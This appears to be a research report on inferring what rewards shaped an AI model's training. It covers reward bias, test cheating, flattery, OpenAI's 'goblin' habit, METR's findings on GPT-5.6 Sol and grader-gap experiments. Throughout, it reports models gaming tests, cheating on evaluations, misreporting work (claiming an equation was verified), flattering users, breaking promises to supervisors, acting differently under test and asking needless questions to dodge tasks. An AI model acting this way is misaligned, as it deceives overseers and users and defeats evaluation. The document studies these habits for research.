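Noise in the reward averages out over many attempts, but bias doesn't. Suppose a plain answer has a true quality of 0.70 and no bias. A worse answer has a true quality of 0.60 but gains 0.15 because it is longer and more flattering. It scores 0.75, so training pushes the model towards it. Other reward sources have biases too. A unit test, for instance, gives full credit to a program that passes without doing what the user wanted.

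### Which habits to expect from which rewards

| Reward source | What the score gets wrong | Habit to look for | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic verifier | Accepts any output that passes, however the model produced it | Altered tests, or code that works only on the test cases | Imitating another model that cheats |
| Model grader | Credits each required point and overlooks errors and padding | Long, confident answers full of claims | Raters who like thorough answers |
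| Preference model or user ratings | People sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy | Flattery | A model grader that also favours agreement |
| User-behaviour signal | Users can't object to an action the model never took | Needless questions, and risky work left undone | Rules that tell the model to ask before acting |

The table omits real-world outcome signals because no developer appears to have reported a habit that came from one.

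#### Automatic verifiers

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the ways coding agents game their tests. Some change the tests or the program that runs them, and some write code that handles only the cases they can see. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the second habit by giving agents one set of tests and hiding another that combined the same features. Every frontier agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. One agent, asked to write a compiler, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

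These results don't prove that a test-based reward taught the habit, since an agent told to pass tests might cheat anyway. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tried to rule out some of the influence of the test itself. Gui gave nine coding models three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in a sealed environment that did not contain the solution. All the models except Claude Opus 4.8 searched for the solution anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and more often on harder tasks.

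The search could not succeed in this environment, so Gui concludes that the models had learned the habit earlier, in training environments that leaked their answers. This is plausible, given the flaws Anthropic found in its own environments, but Gui did not see how any of the models were trained. Gui also did not test OpenAI's models, because they were incompatible with the software.

A reward for using a tool can leave a habit too. After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found the model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Jayjader, a commenter on a Lemmy forum, quotes a passage in which OpenAI blames a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. The passage adds that this "calculator hacking" made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. The reward could have come from a program that counted tool calls or from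 a model grader that failed to detect superficial use.

#### Model graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. A model grader checked each answer against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of items that the answer satisfied:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

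Here wₖ is the weight of item k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader marks the item as satisfied and 0 otherwise. All the weights in the data were positive, so no item could lower the score.

This formula favours long answers. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items. A short answer that makes five correct claims might satisfy four items and score 0.4. A long answer with twenty claims, six of them wrong, might satisfy eight items and score 0.8. If none of the items concerns accuracy or length, the six errors don't lower the score.

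The researchers tested a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which StepFun uses to grade maths and science. They then had three frontier models recheck the items that the trained model had newly learned to satisfy. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one. Both graders made similar mistakes. They sometimes accepted one of two required points, treated something implied as stated, or gave credit for the right general topic.

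Even with the strong grader, training on the rubric made the model's answers worse. Judges with the rubric rated the trained model higher than the original, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in a model whose answers had become four times as long through training.

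Outsiders can measure the length of a released model's answers, and OpenAI has published such figures. HealthBench, the set of health conversations mentioned earlier, uses rubrics, so OpenAI corrects its scores for length. On the main version, the correction takes off 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Average length in characters | Score before correction | Score after correction |
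|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1's answers were 45 per cent longer than GPT-5's. Its raw score was slightly higher, but its corrected score was almost seven points lower. Training on rubrics could produce this pattern, but so could training on a preference model, since preference models also tend to favour length. The later fall shows how quickly a developer can remove a habit, with or without removing the reward that caused it.

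#### User-behaviour signals

The only well-documented habits that models learned from users' behaviour are two in Cursor's Composer, which learned to make broken tool calls on hard tasks and to ask questions instead of making risky edits. An outsider could easily mistake the questions for caution. A model may also ask too many questions because of its developer's safety rules. OpenAI trains its models to follow rules about when to ask for confirmation, and one of its tests looks for models that ask permission as a way of avoiding a task.

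### The goblins

The most detailed public account of a habit traced to its reward is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). Soon after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's answers asked for those words to be included in the check. Since the release, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

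Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they came from. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere.

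The Nerdy instructions could explain some of this difference, because a playful writer might well mention goblins, so OpenAI examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning attempts at the same task that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the attempts with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

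OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread to responses without them. As training went on, mentions without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them, though from a much lower level.

OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5, and describes a loop that could have put them there. The reward favours a playful style, and some high-scoring attempts mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. If developers then train the model to imitate its own attempts, it becomes even more likely to mention goblins. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

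In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 was released without a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers left out. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, told the model not to bring up goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

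Outsiders could have found some of this evidence themselves.

| Finding | Could outsiders have found it? |
|---|---|
| Creature words became more common after GPT-5.1 | Yes, from large samples of answers by the old and new models |
| They were more common in the Nerdy setting | Yes, by asking the same questions in different settings |
| Nerdy produced two-thirds of all mentions | No, this required ChatGPT's usage data |
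| One reward scored creature words higher | No, this required the scores of training attempts |
| Fine-tuning examples contained creature words | No, this required the training data |
| OpenAI told Codex to avoid creatures | Yes, Codex stored the instruction on users' computers |

An outsider who had only the first two findings might reasonably have blamed the Nerdy instructions. The Codex instruction was a better clue, since a company has little reason to tell its model not to mention goblins unless the model keeps doing so, but it still would not have revealed why the model mentioned them.

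Even OpenAI's full explanation does not make clear what produced the reward score. No simple program can judge whether an answer is nerdy, so the score probably came from a model grader or a preference model. The goblins were evidence of one reward, but they would not have helped anyone estimate how much of the training used open-world signals.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025, described earlier, is the main case in which a developer itself linked a habit to users' ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A few days later, it said that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the flattery.

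OpenAI did not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. If OpenAI was right that the changes together weakened its main reward, the flattery depended on the balance between rewards, and the same ratings might have been harmless with a stronger main reward.

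The two posts also leave some doubt about when OpenAI began using the ratings. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second calls it an additional reward introduced in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second post to mean that OpenAI had used the ratings as a reward for the first time, but OpenAI may have already used them in some less direct way. Lowe thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

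The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test before release seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn those ratings had an advantage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' responses.

Neither post gives the amount by which the update flattered people more than the previous version did. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and promised to add one. Outsiders who want to use flattery as an indicator need to run their own test regularly, with the same questions each time, so they can compare each result with earlier ones.

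Flattery is also weaker evidence of training on user ratings than this episode suggests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists it among the known biases of model graders, along with a preference for long answers and for answers that assert their own correctness. A developer that never used customer ratings could therefore still train a flattering model with an entirely closed reward.

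### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had trouble estimating the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, because the model cheated so often. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

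| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's apparent ability differed by a factor of at least 24 depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts, and METR did not consider any of the resulting measurements robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longer tasks, so the model must have cheated every time on those. This resembles Gui's finding that models look for shortcuts mainly on hard tasks.

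The cheating fits training with automatic verifiers, because information about hidden tests is useful only to a model whose work those tests will score. One of OpenAI's examples also fits. In internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when its script had only assigned the expected answer.

Outsiders can infer little about the reward mix from this, however. Every frontier developer probably trains its coding models on tests, so it is no surprise that OpenAI does. The cheating might mean that OpenAI used more of this training than its rivals, had weaker defences in its environments, or did less to correct the result. METR did not attribute the cheating to any particular reward.

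Two models may also behave differently without any difference in rewards. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour in coding comes partly from its greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise persistence. METR believes that the wording of its prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A fair comparison between two developers' models would need the same instructions and level of effort for both.

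METR's result is only weak evidence about whether a developer trains heavily on live use. Cursor's researchers argue that real users notice when a model hasn't done the work, so live training might make cheating rarer. Suppose 60 per cent of developers that train heavily on live use would release a model that cheats this much, compared with 70 per cent of the others. Seeing the cheating would then lower the probability of heavy live use from 20 per cent to 18 per cent.

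METR got its evidence through access that OpenAI provided under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the review softened them much.

### Other ways a model can acquire or lose a habit

#### Copying from other models

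A model can pick up a habit without receiving a reward for it. OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly on answers written by earlier ones, so a habit that an old reward created can pass to a new model by imitation. The habit can also spread between companies if one trains on the output of another's model. Gui found that models from different developers used similar commands to search for answers. The models may have learned this from the same leaky environments, since vendors sell the same products to several developers, or by imitating transcripts from the same model.

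#### Reused training examples

Fine-tuning examples can also preserve a habit after the developer removes the reward. Outsiders who saw goblins in GPT-5.5's outputs could not have told whether the old reward was still active or whether the model was imitating old attempts in its fine-tuning examples. A habit may therefore reflect a reward that the developer used one or two generations earlier.

#### System prompts

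A system prompt is the standing instructions that a product gives its model. It can create a habit, as the Nerdy instructions partly did, or hide one. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt late on a Sunday, and began restoring the old model the next day. Anyone who compared the chatbot's answers that weekend with its answers on Monday might have thought that OpenAI had already retrained it. Testing a model through its API, with no system prompt or a fixed one, avoids most of this problem. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, so users could see how the model behaved without it.

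#### Tests that look like tests

Some habits appear mainly when a model is taking a test. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every kind of conventional test, but only 5.4 per cent of those from real ChatGPT use. A model that can tell the difference this easily may behave differently in the two settings. OpenAI notes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that a model may behave carelessly in a test because it mistakenly believes that nothing real is at stake.

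The researchers instead take real conversations, remove the last answer and have the new model write its own. Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. When the researchers predicted how often different kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Outsiders usually can't see the model's reasoning either, and when the researchers hid it from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1.

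Errors of this size would hide a small change in a habit but not a tenfold one. Detecting rare habits also requires large samples. Calculator hacking occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns in ChatGPT. An outsider would need about 8,500 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to notice that it had become more common.

#### Deliberate correction

Developers try to find and remove bad habits before release, so a released model may show no sign of the reward that encouraged them. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever searched for hidden answers in Gui's tests, although people had reported earlier Claude models doing so. *EvilGenie* (2025), which gives coding agents problems whose tests they can game, found some cheating by all three commercial agents it examined, but less in Anthropic's newer reasoning models. Anthropic almost certainly still uses unit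 tests as rewards, but it may have repaired its training environments, penalised cheating or both.

A habit could also disappear because the model has learned to hide it, and outsiders who see only its behaviour can't tell whether it has. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because OpenAI was catching and reporting the problem. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such habits, since they might have learned to evade detection.

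When developers train a habit out of their models, its absence becomes weaker evidence about the reward they used, but its presence can remain just as informative. Suppose that 20 per cent of developers train heavily on live use and that, before any correction, 60 per cent of them would have a noticeably flattering model, as would 40 per cent of the others. Seeing flattery would raise the probability that a developer trains heavily on live use from 20 per cent to 27, and seeing none would lower it to 14. If developers of both kinds removed the habit in half of the cases, seeing flattery would still raise the probability to 27 per cent, but seeing none would lower it only to 18. If developers that use live ratings watch for flattery more closely than others do, as OpenAI has had reason to since April 2025, a flattering model might be no more likely to come from one of them than from another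 developer.

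## Experiments that test what a model was rewarded for

An outsider who only observes a model can't tell apart two explanations that predict the same behaviour. Suppose a coding model nearly always writes tidy code. It may have learned to serve users, who like tidy code, or to earn points from a grader that scores tidy code highly. As long as the grader gives high scores to the code users like, collecting more answers won't show which explanation is right. An experimenter can instead change what the model has learned about the grader and see whether its code changes too.

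A model's written reasoning sometimes hints at what it was rewarded for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. A model can also respond to a grader without writing anything about it. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where its written reasoning never mentioned a grader.

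An experimenter could tell the model in the prompt what its grader prefers, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one example the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

### Teaching two copies opposite facts

Højmark and colleagues work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They change what a model has learned about its grader by fine-tuning it on invented documents. A language model writes thousands of fictional news articles, company memos and academic papers set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's automatic graders prefer a certain style of Python code. The researchers train the model being tested to predict this text, as in pretraining, and it learns the invented preference much as it would a real fact. The documents never describe an AI model adopting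 the style, because the model being tested could then copy that behaviour.

One set of documents isn't enough to show that a model is pursuing reward. Suppose the grader in the documents prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to longer for-loops. If the model starts to write more comprehensions, it may be pursuing reward, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers ran into this problem in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents in which European Union law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

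They therefore train two copies of the model. For the first copy, the grader prefers comprehensions and a rival authority, such as users, prefers loops. For the second, the preferences are the other way round. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader prefers f, rival prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, rival prefers f)

Here f is the feature, such as a comprehension, and R is the share of outputs that contain it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 per cent of its outputs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 60 points, which suggests the model follows the grader. A model that followed users instead might produce 30 and 90 per cent, a gap of −60. If a model ignored both, its two copies would use comprehensions equally often and the gap would be zero.

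The researchers also report the 60-point gap as 3.0 in log-odds, the scale used earlier to compare test scores.

They repeated the test with two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The rival authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation, which served as a control because a coding model is unlikely to give it much weight. Comparing every pair of the four authorities on all three style choices takes 36 fine-tuned copies of each model.

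### What the grader gap showed

The researchers first tried the method on models with known tendencies by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the authority each version was trained to please. On three other coding tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

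Redwood Research provided two models for a harder check. It had trained them to cheat on coding tasks, and both had learned to edit the files containing the unit tests. Højmark and colleagues' documents didn't mention this trick, but both models had larger grader gaps than their unmodified versions.

| Model | Behaviour measured | Grader gap before | Grader gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Using comprehensions | 33 points | 86 points, after training to cheat |
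| Kimi K2.5 | Using comprehensions | 2 points | 15 points, after training to cheat |
| o3 | Breaking a promise | 16 points, early in training | 78 points, late in training |

The first two rows average the gaps against the three rival authorities. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted the cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference in the table.

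The o3 results come from four checkpoints of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed only to improve abilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader gap on style grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The grader gap clearly grew on two of the four main tests, and the results on the other two were mixed.

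The last row of the table concerns honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor never to use a restricted tool, but it can complete its coding task only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when the grader rewarded completion and 9 per cent when it rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model suffers a penalty unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, gave the same pattern.

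The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before any of this fine-tuning. A simple explanation is that its training had mostly rewarded finished tasks, so it learned nothing new from the documents about completion. In one transcript, the model reasoned that its answers usually pass if the tests do. This would be a direct clue that its training used an automatic verifier, but the researchers picked the transcript as an illustration, and the model had just been trained on thousands of documents about code graders.

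The evidence that the gap grows during training comes from one run of one model family, and most of the tests were short programming tasks. The checkpoints lacked the safety training that developers give a model before release, so the released o3 may behave differently. A small gap is hard to interpret because it could mean that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it failed to recall the documents. Fine-tuning of this kind can also damage a model's reasoning, and *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that it often did.

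The change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more reliable than the size of the gap. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive than those about users, they would inflate the gap for both versions and leave the change largely unaffected. Comparisons between developers are less reliable. The documents described OpenAI's graders and leadership, which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is unlikely to treat as its own, so the difference between 33 and 2 points doesn't show that OpenAI relied more on graders.

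### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. Reward-seeking is a general tendency to choose behaviour according to what the model believes its grader rewards. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In their summary for OpenAI's research blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they give the example of a model that marks every difficult unit test to be skipped. It may have learned this as a fixed habit, with no representation of a grader. A reward-seeker, meanwhile, can behave well as long as its grader rewards good work.

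A large grader gap is therefore evidence about how a model chooses its behaviour, but it doesn't identify the source of the rewards in training. Comparing the grader with users doesn't reliably separate closed rewards from open ones, even though the grader in the documents is an automatic program and users are outside the developer's system. A model that follows users may have been trained on rewards from their behaviour, or it may just be doing what the people it works for want. Developers try to produce the second kind of model with closed rewards, so a preference for users is weak evidence of live training.

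The test could still help outsiders see where graders have had the most influence. The researchers expect a model to attend to graders more in coding tasks that resemble its training environments, for example, than in ordinary chat. An outsider could measure the gap for law, medicine and fiction as well as for code. A larger gap in one field would suggest heavier training against graders there, provided the model recalled the invented documents equally well in every field.

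### Recovering the reward from behaviour

Researchers can also try to infer the reward itself through inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a model's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For language models, they usually compare a tuned model's answers with those it gave before tuning, and they check the method on models whose reward they already know.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to infer what two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, had been rewarded for. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, then fitted a new scorer to rate the trained models' non-toxic answers above toxic ones from the original models. The scorer sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. When the smaller model's original training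 had gone badly, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, worked with a larger model, Llama-2-7B. Their method rests on the objective described earlier, r − β · D, in which β sets the penalty for drift. A model that maximises this objective perfectly gives each answer y a probability that satisfies

r(y) = β × ln(p_tuned(y) / p_base(y)) + constant

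The constant is the same for every answer to one question, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a long answer from 2 to 8 per cent and lowers that of a short one from 6 to 3 per cent. With β equal to 1, the long answer's reward is higher by ln 4 − ln 0.5, or about 2.1. With β equal to 0.1, it is higher by only 0.2. An outsider who doesn't know β can rank the answers but can't tell how much their rewards differ. If a developer sets β to zero, as some do, the formula doesn't apply.

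Outsiders often can't see the probability a model assigns to a whole answer, but Beigi and colleagues' method needs only the answers. They put one answer from the tuned model among four from the base model and train a scorer to pick it out. After training on thousands of questions, the scorer approximates the original reward.

In tests on five known reward models, the recovered reward agreed with the true one on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs of answers. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if both put all the answers in the same order, was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but it is the highest figure in the results.) After a fresh copy of the base model was trained on each recovered reward, GPT-4 preferred the copy's answers to those of the original tuned model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, so the two were hard to tell apart.

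The same work breaks a recovered reward into features. For a model that had learned to write too much, these included repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. Finding the harmful features requires roughly 100 to 500 answers already known to exploit the reward, so the method is less useful for detecting a habit that nobody has noticed.

#### Several rewards can fit the same behaviour

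All of these methods are limited because different rewards can produce identical behaviour. If a tuned model's answers are always both longer and politer than the base model's, the reward may have favoured length, politeness or both. Joselowitz and colleagues found, for example, that eight of their scorers sorted sentences about equally well, although some mainly punished toxic language and others mainly rewarded clean language.

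More varied answers can reduce the ambiguity. In the example, a few short but polite answers would help separate the two explanations. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. The method starts with a wide range and uses the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier to judge how well each reward explains the tuned model's answers. The range should narrow with each new batch of answers. If it widens instead, the evidence may conflict or the assumed form of the reward may be wrong. The range also shows which questions are too different from the sample for the estimate to be reliable.

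#### Splitting a reward into objectives

*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) comes closest to measuring the mix of reward signals. Its system, Obj-Disco, expresses a reward as a weighted sum of objectives in plain language. A language model reads answers from successive checkpoints and suggests objectives that might explain the changes. The system keeps the objective that best accounts for the reward's scores, then looks for another to explain the remaining part of the scores.

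In one example, Chen and colleagues used Obj-Disco to analyse a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. It gave a weight of 0.35 to specific practical advice, 0.27 to longer answers and 0.08 to greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts, which nobody would have listed as a goal. Obj-Disco found an undesirable objective of this kind in 59 per cent of 34 trials, compared with 44 per cent for a method that chose from a fixed list of 15 objectives.

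To check the results, the researchers trained models on the objectives Obj-Disco found. These models earned more than 90 per cent as much reward as models trained on the true signal. But when participants saw sample answers and had to choose the matching objective from four options, they were right only 40 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing.

### Who can run these experiments

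| Method | What the experimenter needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on opposite documents | The ability to train the model on new text | Anyone, for open-weight models |
| Comparing tuned and base models | Many answers from both versions | Anyone, if the developer releases both |
| Obj-Disco | Checkpoints from during training and the reward's scores | The developer, or researchers who train their own models |

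Højmark and colleagues ran their open-weight experiments on Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab. The experiments need relatively little computing power. The 36 copies of one model train on about 720 million tokens in total. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that takes roughly 4 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the illustrative training run of 10^26 operations. Writing documents that reliably affect a model's behaviour is harder than getting the computing power, and the researchers had to revise theirs many times.

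The o3 experiments depended on checkpoints that only OpenAI had. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning of their released models, but they choose which models to offer and can restrict the training data. Outsiders also can't get the base version of most closed models. They could compare two successive releases instead, but the releases would differ in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as well as in rewards.

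Obj-Disco usually fitted the reward less well when Chen and colleagues gave it only the base and final models, without the checkpoints in between. It also found the undesirable objective in one of four trials instead of three of four. Even this version used the reward's scores, which outsiders don't have for a commercial model.

As a result, outsiders can mostly run these tests on open-weight models, whose developers already publish the most about their rewards.

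### Why none of them measures a reward mix

None of these studies estimates what share of a model's training came from each reward source. Part of the difficulty is that a model's behaviour reflects the combined reward. Suppose a rubric gives long answers one extra point, users' reactions take one point away, and a recovered reward shows a net preference of 0.8 points for length. If s is the rubric's share of the episodes, then

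s − (1 − s) = 0.8

and s is 90 per cent. But if users dislike long answers three times as strongly, the equation becomes s − 3(1 − s) = 0.8, and s is 95 per cent. The users' share is then 5 per cent instead of 10, with no change in the model's behaviour. If users and the rubric both liked long answers equally, any split would fit. An outsider would need to know what each source preferred, and how strongly, before calculating its share.

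The sources also apply to different tasks. Answers to coding questions can help recover the reward for coding, but they don't show how many episodes the developer spent on coding compared with chat. The strength of a habit doesn't show this either, because a reward with a narrow purpose can affect answers far outside that purpose, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

Chen and colleagues ran one test with a known mixture, in which the true reward combined three objectives. Language models scored all three, so the source of the reward did not vary. To test whether a method can identify a mix of sources, researchers would have to train several models on known proportions of different sources, such as unit tests and users' reactions, and then see whether the method could recover those proportions from the models' behaviour.

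## Combining the indicators, with checks on cases where the answer is known

No single indicator is enough to show where a developer's rewards come from, so outsiders have to combine several. Intelligence analysts have a method called analysis of competing hypotheses for weighing scattered evidence, which Richards Heuer set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer advises starting by having a group of people with different perspectives list every plausible explanation, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. The analyst then draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The important step is judging how well each item of evidence separates the hypotheses (its "diagnosticity"). Evidence that every hypothesis predicts equally well has no value, however much of it there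 is. According to Dhami (2019), intelligence agencies adopted techniques like this to help analysts think critically and avoid bias, such as looking only for support for an explanation they already favour.

Diagnosticity is the likelihood ratio in words. Heuer's matrix adds the discipline of comparing all the explanations at once.

### Three hypotheses and one table

Three hypotheses cover the possible reward mixes, but they overlap without a threshold. Here, the open-world hypothesis holds if at least a tenth of a model's reinforcement-learning tokens earn rewards from users or from real results. Below that share, the verifier hypothesis holds if automatic verifiers score more of the remaining tokens than model graders and preference models do, and the grader hypothesis holds otherwise. For example, if verifiers score 70 per cent of a model's tokens and live users score 15 per cent, the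 model falls under the open-world hypothesis even though verifiers score most of its tokens.

The table shows how well each hypothesis predicts each observation. The cost to fake is what a developer would have to spend to show the sign without doing the training it indicates. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not measurements.

| Observation | Verifiers | Graders and preference models | Open-world signals | Strength | Delay | Cost to fake |
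|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed company account of rewards from users | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Strong | Months after training starts | High |
| Weights that change several times a day | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Strong, but hard to establish | Hours | High |
| Better real results with no more approval from experts | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Strong | Months after release | High |
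| First job advertisements for online-learning researchers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Moderate | Up to a year before release | Low |
| Switch from buying test-scored tasks to rubric-scored ones | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Moderate | Months before release | High |
| Many more training episodes than the product has sessions | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Moderate | Months after training | Moderate |
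| Technical report that describes only closed rewards | Likely | Likely | Possible | Moderate to weak | Months after training | Low |
| Terms that allow training on users' data | Likely | Likely | Likely | Weak | Before training | Low |
| Fast progress on office work | Possible | Likely | Likely | Weak | None after release | Moderate |
| Cheating on coding tests | Likely | Possible | Possible | Weak | None after release | Low |
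| Long or flattering answers | Possible | Likely | Likely | Weak | None after release | Low |
| Large grader gap in fine-tuning experiments | Possible | Possible | Possible | None | Weeks after release | High |

Most of the useful rows separate open-world signals from closed ones. Only four rows have different entries for verifiers and graders, and three of those are weak. An outsider can therefore hope to learn whether a developer trains heavily on live use, but will find it much harder to learn whether verifiers or graders score the rest of the training.

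The grader gap stays in the table only as a warning, because a large gap is easy to mistake for evidence that a developer uses many model graders.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an outsider gives the open-world hypothesis a 20 per cent chance, which is odds of 0.25, and then finds three indicators with a likelihood ratio of 3 each. If they are independent, the odds become

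0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

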